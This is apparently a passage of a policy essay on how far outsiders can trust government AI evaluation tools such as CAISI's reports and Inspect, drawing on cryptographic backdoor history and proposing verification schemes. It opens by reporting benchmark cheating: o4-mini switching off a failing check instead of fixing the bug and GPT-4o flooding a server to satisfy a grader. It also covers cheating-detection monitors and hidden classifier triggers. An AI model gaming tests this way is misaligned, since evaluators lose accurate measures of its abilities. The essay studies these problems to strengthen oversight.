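Others satisfied the grader without doing the task. OpenAI's o4-mini was supposed to fix a bug that made a built-in check fail, but it switched the check off. In CVE-Bench, GPT-4o was supposed to use a particular flaw to make a server stop responding, but it flooded the server with data instead. The grader recorded a success because it checked only whether the server had stopped responding.

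Hamin and Edelman found successful cheating in at least 0.3% of the Cybench records, about the same share of the SWE-bench Verified records, and 4.8% of the CVE-Bench records. Even these low rates can matter when two models have similar scores. CAISI's CVE-Bench results covered only 15 tasks, so a model that always passed one of them through a loophole would gain almost seven percentage points. A model that did what the evaluator intended would not get those points and would look less capable.

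The problem will probably grow. CAISI's *Background* to the findings cites an experiment in which researchers made benchmark tasks impossible to solve honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and the more capable ones generally cheated more.

CAISI could not read every record by hand, so it built a review tool on Inspect. Three AI models rate each record from 1 to 10 for confidence that cheating occurred. The published results count cases with an average rating of at least 5, according to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. Staff checked the successful cases themselves, but the tool may have missed others. Correcting the original scores therefore required another set of graders and another threshold.

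During the investigation, CAISI also found that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. It learned this from their published records, because the benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify either setting. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says the center would run coding tests offline from then on and allow limited internet access for cybersecurity tests.

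One remedy it suggests is to add checks hidden from the agent. These make cheating harder, but outsiders have less to inspect if the evaluator also hides them from the public. Developers can also close specific loopholes, as *CVE-Bench v2.0* describes for CVE-Bench. Scores from before and after such changes may then measure different things under almost the same name.

CAISI published all this about its own evaluations, including its mistakes, which is a point in its favour. It could do so because it had kept full records. Someone with only the benchmark's code and the final scores would have found few of these cases.

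### How much a user can check

The table lists the main kinds of government contribution, starting with the easiest to check.

| Contribution | What a user can check | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation runner, such as Inspect | The code, and the record of each run | That someone has reviewed this version and the packages it needs |
| Security patch | The code, and how the system behaves with and without it | That reviewers would have noticed a subtle flaw |
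| Public test with a fixed scoring rule | Every question, answer and score | The author's reasons for choosing these questions |
| Public test with a model as grader | The same, and whether another grader agrees | The grader's judgement on answers nobody has reread |
| Test with secret questions | The runner, and any sample questions | That the secret questions are fair and have correct answers |
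| Classifier with published weights | Its errors on the user's own data, and known types of back door | That it has no hidden trigger |
| Classifier that relies on a closed model | Its errors on the user's own data | The same, plus how the closed model works |

Secret questions rank above published weights because the agency could resolve doubts about the questions by showing them to an independent expert. An agency may be unable to prove that its classifier has no back door, however open it is, because even its own experts cannot interpret the weights.

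A contribution that is easy to check can still be dangerous. A bad security patch can give an attacker control of the whole computer, while a bad test mostly produces a wrong number. The risk from a classifier that only blocks messages is somewhere in between. Like most of SELinux's hooks, it can only refuse, so if someone who knows its trigger gets past it, the user is no worse off than without a filter, unless they dropped other protections because of it. A classifier that decides what an agent may do on its own is riskier, because its approval can set off real actions.

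The comparison with SELinux works well for evaluation runners and sandboxes, because outsiders can read, repair and replace the code. It works less well for test sets, where the main worry is the choice of questions, and it fails for classifiers. When SELinux's policy weakened a kernel protection, developers could find the cause and change it. Someone who finds a mistake in a classifier usually has to retrain the classifier, which may introduce new mistakes.

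Dual_EC_DRBG is a closer parallel for classifiers, since in both cases an author can publish everything and still keep a secret that outsiders cannot detect. But cryptographers knew that a number that would open Dual_EC_DRBG's back door had to exist, and were unsure only whether anyone had it. A classifier may have no back door, or it may have a weakness that works like one but arose by accident. Accident was not a plausible explanation for Q.

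The remedies also differ. NIST could have replaced Q without harming the generator. A classifier's weights are harder to replace because they are what make it useful. The nearest equivalent is for users to retrain the classifier with their own random numbers, which would remove any tampering with the original weights but not the effects of poisoned training data. Singapore's LionGuard 2 is small enough for users to afford this, but GovTech released only part of the training data.

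## How an agency's independence affects trust in its tools

Since January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute has changed its name twice and its leadership several times, and its staff have reportedly begun answering informally to the White House. These changes cannot add a flaw to a copy of AgentDojo-Inspect that a user downloaded from the institute that month. But they give the user reason to reconsider her trust in whatever she cannot check, such as the next version, the agency's secret test questions and the results it decides not to publish.

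### Three names in three years

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in late 2023. Leading developers agreed to share details of their models, and the institute and its British counterpart tested some of those models together before release. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), removing "safety" from its name and abandoning much of its original purpose.

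The latest name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, and on 29 September 2026 he signed an executive order called "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". NASA cites the order at the top of a public explainer, Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024). The 2026 renaming therefore looks like part of a government-wide change in vocabulary, unlike the 2025 renaming, which changed the agency's job.

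NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's present mandate, which includes tasks that would suit any testing body: developing guidelines, making voluntary agreements with developers, and leading unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The centre also coordinates with the Defense Department and the "Intelligence Community" on evaluation methods and on the evaluations themselves. It assesses "adversary" systems, including for back doors. Abroad, it represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and works with NIST staff to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards".

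Cooperation with intelligence agencies has an innocent explanation, since they know how real attackers work, but outsiders may not learn what those agencies contributed. NIST's 2016 rules commit it to naming any agency that helps write a cryptographic standard, but the centre's mandate contains no similar commitment for AI tests. The goal of "dominance" raises a separate problem. Most governments promote their own industries in standards bodies, but few write that goal into the mandate of the office that evaluates foreign products.

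### A small budget and a line to the White House

*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November 2026, reports that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. In April 2026 the centre hired a director, who was fired within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

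Two former officials told the AP that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry, though nobody has shown that this has happened.

An informal arrangement is harder to judge than a formal one because nobody has written down who may ask for what. For instance, outsiders blamed NIST for a Clipper chip decision that its members had opposed.

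Some people quoted by the AP think being close to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. British experience gives this view some support. The taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute reported directly to the prime minister and started with £100 million, and within a year of its launch the government had released Inspect. Even a fully independent testing body may achieve very little if no one in power listens to it.

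This is a good argument for why a government might want the arrangement, but it gives outsiders no reason to believe the results. Extra money would make the results more credible only if the centre spent it on better tests and still published findings that embarrassed the White House. The AP reported no increase in the centre's budget.

### What stopped and what continued

*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, June 2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* story that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. The *Journal* cited several people familiar with the matter. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the AP wrote that the centre had "stopped publishing its research".

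The public record does not fully support this. CAISI (2026) completed an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July and released it on 17 July. Assessments of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and of GLM-5.3 followed on 23 July and 17 September. By December, NIST's news page also listed a guide to handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

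So if the June 2026 order was as broad as the reports suggested, it lasted only a few weeks or had exceptions, probably for assessments of Chinese models. Every model assessment visible on NIST's page since the centre became CAISI in June 2025 is of a Chinese model. The last entry for pre-release testing of an American model dates from when the centre was still the Safety Institute. The order therefore cannot fully explain the lack of reports devoted to American models, because the centre had stopped publishing them well before it.

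The reports still include American models for comparison. The assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, gives scores for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so readers can learn from it how well Mythos Preview hacks. But NIST's list shows only what the centre released, and Congress asked about what it may have finished and held back. If an agency publishes only on foreign products, its readers can get a slanted picture even when it describes each product accurately.

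### Measuring DeepSeek

CAISI published its first big report on Chinese models on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with American ones and found them behind on performance, cost and security. An agent built on the most secure of the three was, on average, 12 times as likely as the American agents to obey malicious instructions hidden in its data. Lutnick said the report showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

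Eric Hartford, an independent developer of open models, replied that the report was political and had found no back door or malicious code. He had a point about Lutnick's remarks, which went further than the test results. A model that is easy to trick puts its users at risk, but that weakness does not show that its maker meant to harm them.

The next DeepSeek evaluation, published in May 2026, explained its method in more detail. CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures suggested about two months.

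CAISI reached its estimate with item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the odds that the model solves the task are e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, then converted ability to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus's odds of solving any given task were about 3.1 times DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek V4 would solve a task half the time, Opus would solve it about 76% of the time. CAISI then looked for the date when American models had reached DeepSeek's level.

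The individual results show where the gap came from.

| Test | Can outsiders see the questions? | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Yes | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Yes | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Yes | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 94% | 96% |
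| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | No | 63% | 46% |

DeepSeek V4 led on four of the first six tests and was at most five points behind on the other two. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on the remaining three tests, two of which use questions that are not public. CAISI gave each of its five subject areas equal weight, so the single test of abstract reasoning counted as much as the three mathematics tests combined.

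The secret tests deserve more trust for good reason. DeepSeek could not have trained on PortBench, whereas every strong model scores above 90% in mathematics, so those scores no longer separate them. CAISI also says it fixed its overall set of tests in advance rather than choosing them by their results. The hacking test is public and shows a similar gap, though CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a sample of the tasks. Still, DeepSeek cannot check whether PortBench's questions are fair, and without the secret tests the estimate of eight months would probably have been smaller.

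In the same evaluation, DeepSeek's model was cheaper to run than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests, by as much as 53%. An office that wrote whatever suited American companies would have had little reason to include this result.

### Could anyone rerun the GLM tests?

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is the fullest of the reports. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and about as capable overall as an American model from six months earlier. None of 31 publicly available attacks hijacked it in CAISI's tests. But the model never refused in ten agent tasks that involved building working attacks on software, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

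CAISI downloaded GLM's weights and ran them on servers it rented, using Inspect for the agent tests. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set up the model properly. For the mathematics tests, it used a prompt Z.ai recommended, without which GLM's scores were 5–10% lower. Both steps suggest that CAISI honestly tried to show the model at its best.

Anyone with enough computing power could repeat most of the capability tests on GLM-5.2, since eight of the nine use public questions. But CAISI ran the capability tests on the American models, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with their outer layer of safeguards switched off, and the public cannot obtain those versions. An outsider could therefore confirm GLM-5.2's score but not the size of the gap between it and the American models.

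An outsider could rerun the ten agent tasks in which GLM-5.2 never refused, because they come from ExploitBench, a public test of building attacks from known flaws. The other tests of security and safeguards use three private sets of questions. Publishing a list of dangerous biology questions would be irresponsible, so some of this secrecy is unavoidable. The safeguard tests also compared GLM-5.2 running on its own with American models that had extra filters. CAISI disclosed this and explained that the setup matches how people would use each model, but the result still reflects the filters as well as the models.

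Access to the full records would help readers explain small inconsistencies between reports. In July CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the full ExploitBench test, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Fifteen days after the date on that report, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave the same model 24% on the same test. Neither publication explains the difference. The most likely cause is a change in the set-up, which would not alter any conclusion, but readers have no way to confirm that the set-up changed.

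The GLM-5.2 assessment also reports no test for back doors, although the centre's mandate mentions them. The omission is understandable because the available detectors are so unreliable, but it means the report is not evidence either way about whether GLM-5.2 has a back door.

### What other testers found

Outsiders can't rerun all of CAISI's tests, so the best check on them is whether people outside the American government get similar results. On hacking, they mostly do. CAISI put GLM-5.2 about four months behind the frontier, and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind. UK AISI works closely with CAISI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two had no ties.

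GLM-5.3 has had more scrutiny. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reported that the model could build complete attacks by itself and that simple tricks got past its safeguards 64–100% of the time. Anthropic sells a competing product, so it has an interest in that result. Epoch AI, a research group with no model to sell, also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models, six to seven months behind closed ones (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

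Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model, on 30 October. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), the main finding was that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code.

These results make it unlikely that CAISI invented or badly distorted its findings about hacking. They do not cover its private tests of biology safeguards, for which readers have only CAISI's word.

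### Unpublished tests for American models

While CAISI was publishing its methods for testing Chinese models, the White House was preparing a separate framework for American ones. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set a deadline for the framework, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in August that officials had met it, in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The tests, which are voluntary for developers, are meant to measure a model's hacking ability before wide release.

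The administration has not published the framework. Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement over the documents in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later wrote to the group declining to produce key documents.

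Some secrecy about the tasks would be reasonable here too, but that does not justify withholding the whole framework. Officials could say who runs the tests, what counts as a worrying result and what happens afterwards without revealing the questions. As it is, an outsider can't tell whether a model passed a hard test, passed an easy one or was never tested.

Readers can examine much of the American government's case against a Chinese model in the published reports, but they have to take its dealings with American developers on trust. That difference is awkward for CAISI even if it had no part in the decision.

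### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two U.S. House committees published the results of a seven-month joint investigation, announced in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Investigators obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and received classified briefings.

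The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, mainly because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models. They compared the models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove. Their first group of recommendations focuses on building an American alternative. The public cannot evaluate some of the evidence because it is in a classified annex.

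The foreword fairly cites NIST's finding that Z.ai had made the most cyber-capable open-weight model as evidence of the danger. But the chairmen also wrote that it was no longer safe to assume Chinese models were six months behind, particularly in cybersecurity. A month earlier, Epoch AI had estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind, so the chairmen had some support, though the question was less settled than they suggested.

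Another finding is that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. Research on hidden triggers supports this, but that research applies equally to models from California. The chairmen added that a company adopting a model also adopts its developers' priorities and assumptions, though a company in Shanghai could raise the same concern about a test written in Washington.

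CAISI cannot control how politicians use its work, and its own reports are more careful, qualifying many findings with "probably". A foreign reader may still notice that the office measuring Chinese models belongs to a government whose legislators want to replace those models. The centre has also agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI for federal purchasing, so its tests could directly affect sales. RSA's history with Dual_EC_DRBG showed how much government purchasing can influence what companies build.

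### Britain's change of name

Britain was the first to drop "safety" from its institute's name. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at a security conference in Munich. He said it would focus on serious risks such as cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. It would also work more closely with national security bodies, including the Defence Ministry's science laboratory, and set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

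On paper, the British institute is no more independent than the American centre, CAISI. It is part of a government department and answers to ministers. Its links to GCHQ are at least as close as any CAISI has disclosed with American intelligence. GCHQ's director sat on the institute's advisory board from early on, and GCHQ's cyber defence staff helped secure the institute's tests in 2026.

The institute's new name did no visible harm to Inspect. Most of the people who have contributed code to it started after the change or shortly before it. The count of contributors is cumulative, so it would not reveal anyone who quietly left, but it does show that plenty of developers were willing to start working with an institute that had "security" in its name.

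Britain's institute may have attracted less suspicion for several reasons. Kyle's change narrowed the institute's subject but did not task it with making Britain dominant. The institute has had a larger budget and, as far as the public knows, nobody has ordered it to stop publishing. In August 2026 it also disclosed that agents in its own tests had acted against real people, which a captured agency would be tempted to hide. CAISI, the American body, earned similar credit when it published its findings on cheating in its own evaluations. But most outsiders know CAISI through verdicts they can only partly check, whereas they know the British institute through software they can read.

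### How it looks from other countries

A developer at Z.ai has the strongest reasons for distrust. The US Commerce Department, CAISSI's parent, has put Z.ai on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to the company, and CAISSI's mandate classes Chinese systems as an adversary's. The developer can still download Inspect and the public tests, run them on a machine with no internet connection and dispute the scores. She can't check PortBench or the private safeguard tests this way.

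For a European regulator, the clause about foreign regulation may matter more than the one about intelligence. American officials might call the European Union's AI Act burdensome. If CAISI proposed a lenient test as an international standard, the regulator would have to ask whether it reflected the centre's technical judgement or its duty to protect American companies. She could read all of the test's code and still not know. British tools avoid that conflict, though a German who remembers the Snowden documents may see little difference between GCHQ and the NSA.

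Governments with their own testers can compare results, as Japan was able to do with GLM-5.3, but a country without them has to choose whose findings to believe. Agreement between bodies with different interests is probably more useful to such a country than one body's assurance that it is independent. For example, if Washington and Beijing both found that a model helped people build weapons, their lack of neutrality would hardly matter.

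### What surveys measure

The best international survey of trust in governments to regulate AI comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. It interviewed 28,333 adults in 25 countries between January and April 2025, by telephone, face to face or online depending on the country. It asked how much they trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively.

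In the median country, 55% trusted their own government to do this, while 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. Trust in one's own government ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece, and Americans were almost evenly divided. Pew finished its interviews before CAISI existed, so the results don't reflect the changes since then.

Pew had also asked Americans in August 2024 how much confidence they had in their government to regulate AI effectively. Of 5,410 adults, 62% had little or none. So did 53% of a separate sample of 1,013 AI experts, whom Pew had found mainly through lists of conference speakers.

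Neither survey measures trust in code. Pew asked about regulation, and most of the people it surveyed have probably never heard of Inspect or Dioptra. Someone may expect a government to regulate badly and still think its programmers write good software. A useful survey would ask developers which government tools they had considered, which they had rejected, and whether they rejected any because of who wrote them. No published survey appears to have done this, so the effect of CAISI's troubles on the use of its code is unknown.

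## Ways to make government contributions checkable

An agency that wants wary developers to use its code can reduce how much they have to take on trust by letting outsiders check the product or by giving up some control over it. All the arrangements below take time or money, and some work only if the agency plans for them before it picks a constant or trains a model.

### Constants that anyone can recalculate

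X25519, the elliptic-curve method that most browsers pair with ML-KEM, uses the curve y² = x³ + Ax² + x. *Elliptic Curves for Security* (Langley, 2016) gives the rule for choosing A and a short script that applies it. The script tries whole numbers from 3 upwards, skipping any for which A − 2 is not divisible by four. It stops at the first A for which the number of points is eight times a prime on the curve and four times a prime on a companion curve. Anyone can rerun the script to confirm that the result is 486,662.

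Whoever ran the script could not pick a convenient A. But the calculation also starts from a large prime number, and Langley does not give all the practical reasons for choosing one prime over another.

A designer can also try several rules and choose the one that gives the result they want. Brainpool, a German group, derived its curves from the digits of *e*, the base of natural logarithms, to avoid suspicion of rigging them. But it could have used π, a different hash function or a longer seed. Twenty constants, ten hash functions and ten seed lengths give 2,000 plausible procedures, each with a different result. Bernstein, Chou and colleagues concluded in *How to manipulate curve standards* (2014) that this freedom could be enough to produce a curve with a property that only one in a million has. The best protection is to fix the procedure before anybody can know what it will produce, for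 example by taking the seed from a future lottery draw.

In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, Valsorda offers $12,288 to anyone who can work out where the seeds behind NIST's curves came from. He thinks rigid rules are overrated, because reasonable people can defend many different choices, and he doubts that the NSA rigged the seeds, since a weakness common enough to exploit that way would probably have been found in 25 years. By one second-hand account, Jerry Solinas of the NSA made the seeds in 1997 by hashing sentences like "Jerry deserves a raise," then lost the exact wording when his computer was replaced. He died in 2023. Writing the sentences down would have taken little effort. NIST's 2016 rules, NISTIR 7977, make such a loss less likely by requiring contributions in writing.

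A public procedure is also of little use if nobody runs it. The BADA55 Research Team (2015) found that none of Brainpool's curves below 512 bits came from the procedure in Brainpool's own standard. That procedure had been public for ten years, but apparently nobody had checked the curves against it. A different procedure, published later, does produce them, so the mismatch was probably a mistake.

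The same approach could work for AI tools. An agency with 5,000 candidate test questions could publish the list's hash and use next week's lottery numbers to pick 500 of them. This would show that it had not picked a convenient sample, though the 5,000 might still be slanted. The agency could also set a classifier's threshold by a rule, such as the strictest setting that blocks no more than 1% of a published set of harmless messages. The 1% is a judgement, but everyone can see and dispute it.

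### Matching the release to the source

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a Debian Linux system were taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to a back door in xz, a compression program that many Linux systems rely on. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that part of the back door was only in the release archives, the packaged files from which Linux distributions build the program. The rest was in the public repository, disguised as test data, and did nothing by itself. Someone could have read all the program code in the repository without finding the part that switched the back door on.

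The archives carried a valid signature. A signature lets users confirm that a file came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since. Signing takes little effort and is an effective defence against a hijacked download site, but the malicious maintainer, who used the name Jia Tan, had signed these archives. Likewise, a user who distrusts the NSA learns little from a genuine NSA signature.

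Comparing each archive with the repository also turns up legitimate differences, because maintainers often add generated files such as manuals and set-up scripts. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025) describes checking them all as "hard and boring work for humans".

Reproducible builds automate much of the checking. Developers remove anything that varies between builds, such as the date, so that the same source code and tools always produce an identical file. Two people who distrust each other can then build the program separately and compare the files.

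That alone would not have exposed the back door. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, points out that xz was already reproducible, so everyone who built it from the bad archive would have got the same bad program. He proposes building it once from the archive and once from the repository, and investigating any difference. But if Jia Tan had also put the missing piece in the repository, the two builds would have matched.

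In May 2026 the Debian project made reproducibility a requirement, and its software now blocks new packages that others cannot reproduce and existing ones that stop being reproducible (Debian, *bits from the release team*, 2026). *Reproductibilité obligatoire, tests de paquets binaires et nouvelle architecture* (Sibaud, 2026) reports that about 98% of the packages that work on any type of processor already passed, while 414 failed. Paul Gevers of the release team expects some exceptions. Debian needed years of work to get this far, but computers now do most of the checking, which partly answers the objection that volunteers have no time to review everything.

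Users of Inspect do not have this protection yet. Inspect is a Python package, and Cannon (2026) explains in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* that Python packages do not record which source code they came from, and that many don't list the tools that built them. He suggests that companies that already rebuild packages for their own use could report their results to PyPI, the main Python package site, for other users to see. That would suit Inspect, which has a new release every few days. A wary user would want these checks to come from several countries.

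Even a perfect match shows only that the program was built from the published source. A program that used Dual_EC_DRBG could pass all these checks, because the suspicious constant was public.

### Signed weights and training records

Developers can sign a model much as they sign a program. They calculate a hash of each file, including the weights, and sign the list of hashes. Anyone who downloads a copy can recalculate the hashes and see whether somebody has swapped or altered a file. Signing costs almost nothing, and it also lets testers state exactly which model they tested. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) note in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that researchers testing a model hosted on a company's servers often cannot tell which version they are testing. A signature does not help them because they never receive the file.

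Signing doesn't show how the developer produced the weights. To check that, outsiders need to train the model again with the same training data, code, settings and random numbers. Even then, they may not get the same weights, because chips can add numbers in a different order each time, and tiny rounding differences build up. Reviewers may therefore have to compare how the two models behave, and this comparison could miss a hidden trigger.

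Most reviewers can't afford to retrain a large language model, but small classifiers are more manageable. At ten seconds each, one person could read all 26,207 texts behind Singapore's LionGuard 2 in about 73 hours. She would find slurs labelled as harmless but might miss a few ordinary-looking messages planted to teach the model a trigger.

Publishing the data can harm people too. Forum posts may identify the people who wrote them, and the training data for a classifier that blocks weapons requests would include dangerous questions.

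### Rerunning tests with secret questions

An outsider who reruns an agency's evaluation can catch set-up mistakes and results that the agency exaggerated or invented. She needs the code, the questions, the settings, the exact model and enough computing power, and the agency's full logs also help. But a rerun with the same questions repeats any bias in them, so at least some reviewers should write their own questions.

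Test questions become less useful once published, because developers can train on them. NIST has a programme that keeps its test data secret, which PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes as independent evaluation with "blind datasets". An agency can keep its questions secret during testing and still let outsiders check its work. Before the test, it can publish a hash of the questions, which would expose any later change. It can also let an independent expert read the questions, and release them once it stops using them. Releasing questions means the agency has to keep writing new ones, and it can never release the most dangerous ones.

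In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for working with data its owner will not hand over. The aim, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), is rigorous testing even when the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential. OpenMined's main program, PySyft, lets a researcher send code to the data's owner, who can approve it, run it and return only the result.

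A university could use a system like this to check one of CAISI's private tests. It could send CAISI a different grader to run on the stored answers and get back only the new scores. If the ranking of the models changed, the university would know that the result depended on the grader, without having seen any of the questions. But CAISI would decide which code to approve, and the university would have to trust that CAISI had run the code on the real answers. The agreement covers research on methods and does not commit CAISI to letting anyone audit its tests.

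### Who should do the checking

A rerun is more convincing if the person doing it has no reason to please the agency. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out terms for outside evaluators working inside AI companies. Under these terms, the company should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on the findings. The evaluator should also have full control over what it publishes. An agency could adopt the same terms for people who review its tools.

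Formal independence may not be enough. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the Forum's twelve member organisations share staff, board members and charitable funders with one another and have close ties to the AI industry. If several of them endorse a tool, they may be giving much the same opinion several times, though these ties do not make their findings wrong. Government reviewers could have the same problem, because experts are few and many have worked for, or taken money from, a safety institute.

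In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposed a federal clearinghouse to stop companies from choosing their own auditors. The clearinghouse would set standards for auditors, accredit them, and assign one to each job. Fees from companies that opt in would fund the system. Auditors would then have less reason to go easy on a company in the hope of being hired again.

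The proposal is designed for companies' safety claims. It would work less well for government tools, because one federal body would choose who reviews another. The Federation itself warns that partisan influence over federal agencies is growing. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would instead have a nonprofit run a common fund, with advice from industry and civil society. If several governments paid into such a fund, none could easily use its money to pressure a reviewer.

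Outside review can also create unearned trust. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. An agency could likewise use a shallow review to deflect criticism, so the reviewer should publish a list of what it was not allowed to see.

### Handing the project to others

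An agency can also give its project to a foundation or to outside maintainers, who then decide which changes to accept. In 2014, the NSA gave NiFi, a program for moving data between computer systems, to the Apache Software Foundation. Apache treats contributors as individuals, whoever employs them, and its projects discuss most changes in public. Outsiders can therefore see whether the maintainers ever reject the agency's changes.

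When an agency hands over its software, it gives up the power to set priorities or push through an urgent change, which may be why few agencies do this with software they depend on. Handing over the software doesn't change the existing code, so somebody still has to review it. The handover may also change little in practice if everyone who understands the code still works for the agency.

Funding is another concern, since a foundation may depend on the government that gave it the project, or on companies with products to test. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation has both problems because a regulator founded it and its members include companies. It would help if foundations published how many of their maintainers would lose their pay if the largest funder left. A foundation also has to obey the law where it is based. Linux, for example, removed several Russian maintainers in 2024 to comply with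 US sanctions.

### Checks by several governments

Foreign governments can be good reviewers because some have a strong interest in finding a back door. ISO's delegates showed this when they rejected the NSA's Speck cipher. Members of the international network of AI institutes could similarly rerun one another's tests.

The network's published work so far is more general. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) announced a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated evaluations. Common practices make results easier to compare, but the list is not an endorsement of any particular tool, and members do not vote on one another's code as ISO's delegates did.

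The members' interests also overlap. China does not belong to the network, and Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States share signals intelligence with one another. According to the NIST announcement, CAISI will keep advocating "for U.S. interests" in the network. A rerun by France or Kenya would therefore reassure more people than one by the United Kingdom, although the smaller institutes may not have the staff to do many.

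### Paying maintainers instead of writing code

A government can improve open-source software without writing any of it. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which began in 2022 as the Sovereign Tech Fund, pays developers to maintain and secure widely used projects such as curl, a program for transferring data. The code still comes from people the project already trusts and goes through the usual review.

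Paying maintainers is the most direct way to address the shortage of volunteers. When Jia Tan began helping with xz, one unpaid developer maintained it. A second, paid maintainer might have made a stranger's help less welcome.

Funding can still bring influence. If Reuters was right about the $10 million, the NSA paid RSA to make Dual_EC_DRBG its default without contributing any code to RSA's product. Even open funding comes with national aims. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, report that France paid for the core developers of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, partly to advance its own competitiveness and digital sovereignty. Those aims seem compatible with a good library, but outsiders can judge that only if the government publishes the amount, the tasks it is paying for and any conditions. A grant that specifies a default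 setting is more worrying than one that pays for bug fixes.

Grants also cannot replace everything an agency might contribute. Volunteers have no classified knowledge of how attackers work, and few projects could safely collect the data to train a classifier that blocks weapons requests.

### Taking one classifier through the checks

Suppose an agency with close ties to its country's intelligence service releases a classifier that blocks requests for help with making nerve agents. A software company wants to use it with an open-weight chatbot. The agency publishes the code, the signed weights and 28,000 of the 30,000 messages it used to train the classifier. It withholds the other 2,000 because they contain chemistry that could help someone make a nerve agent.

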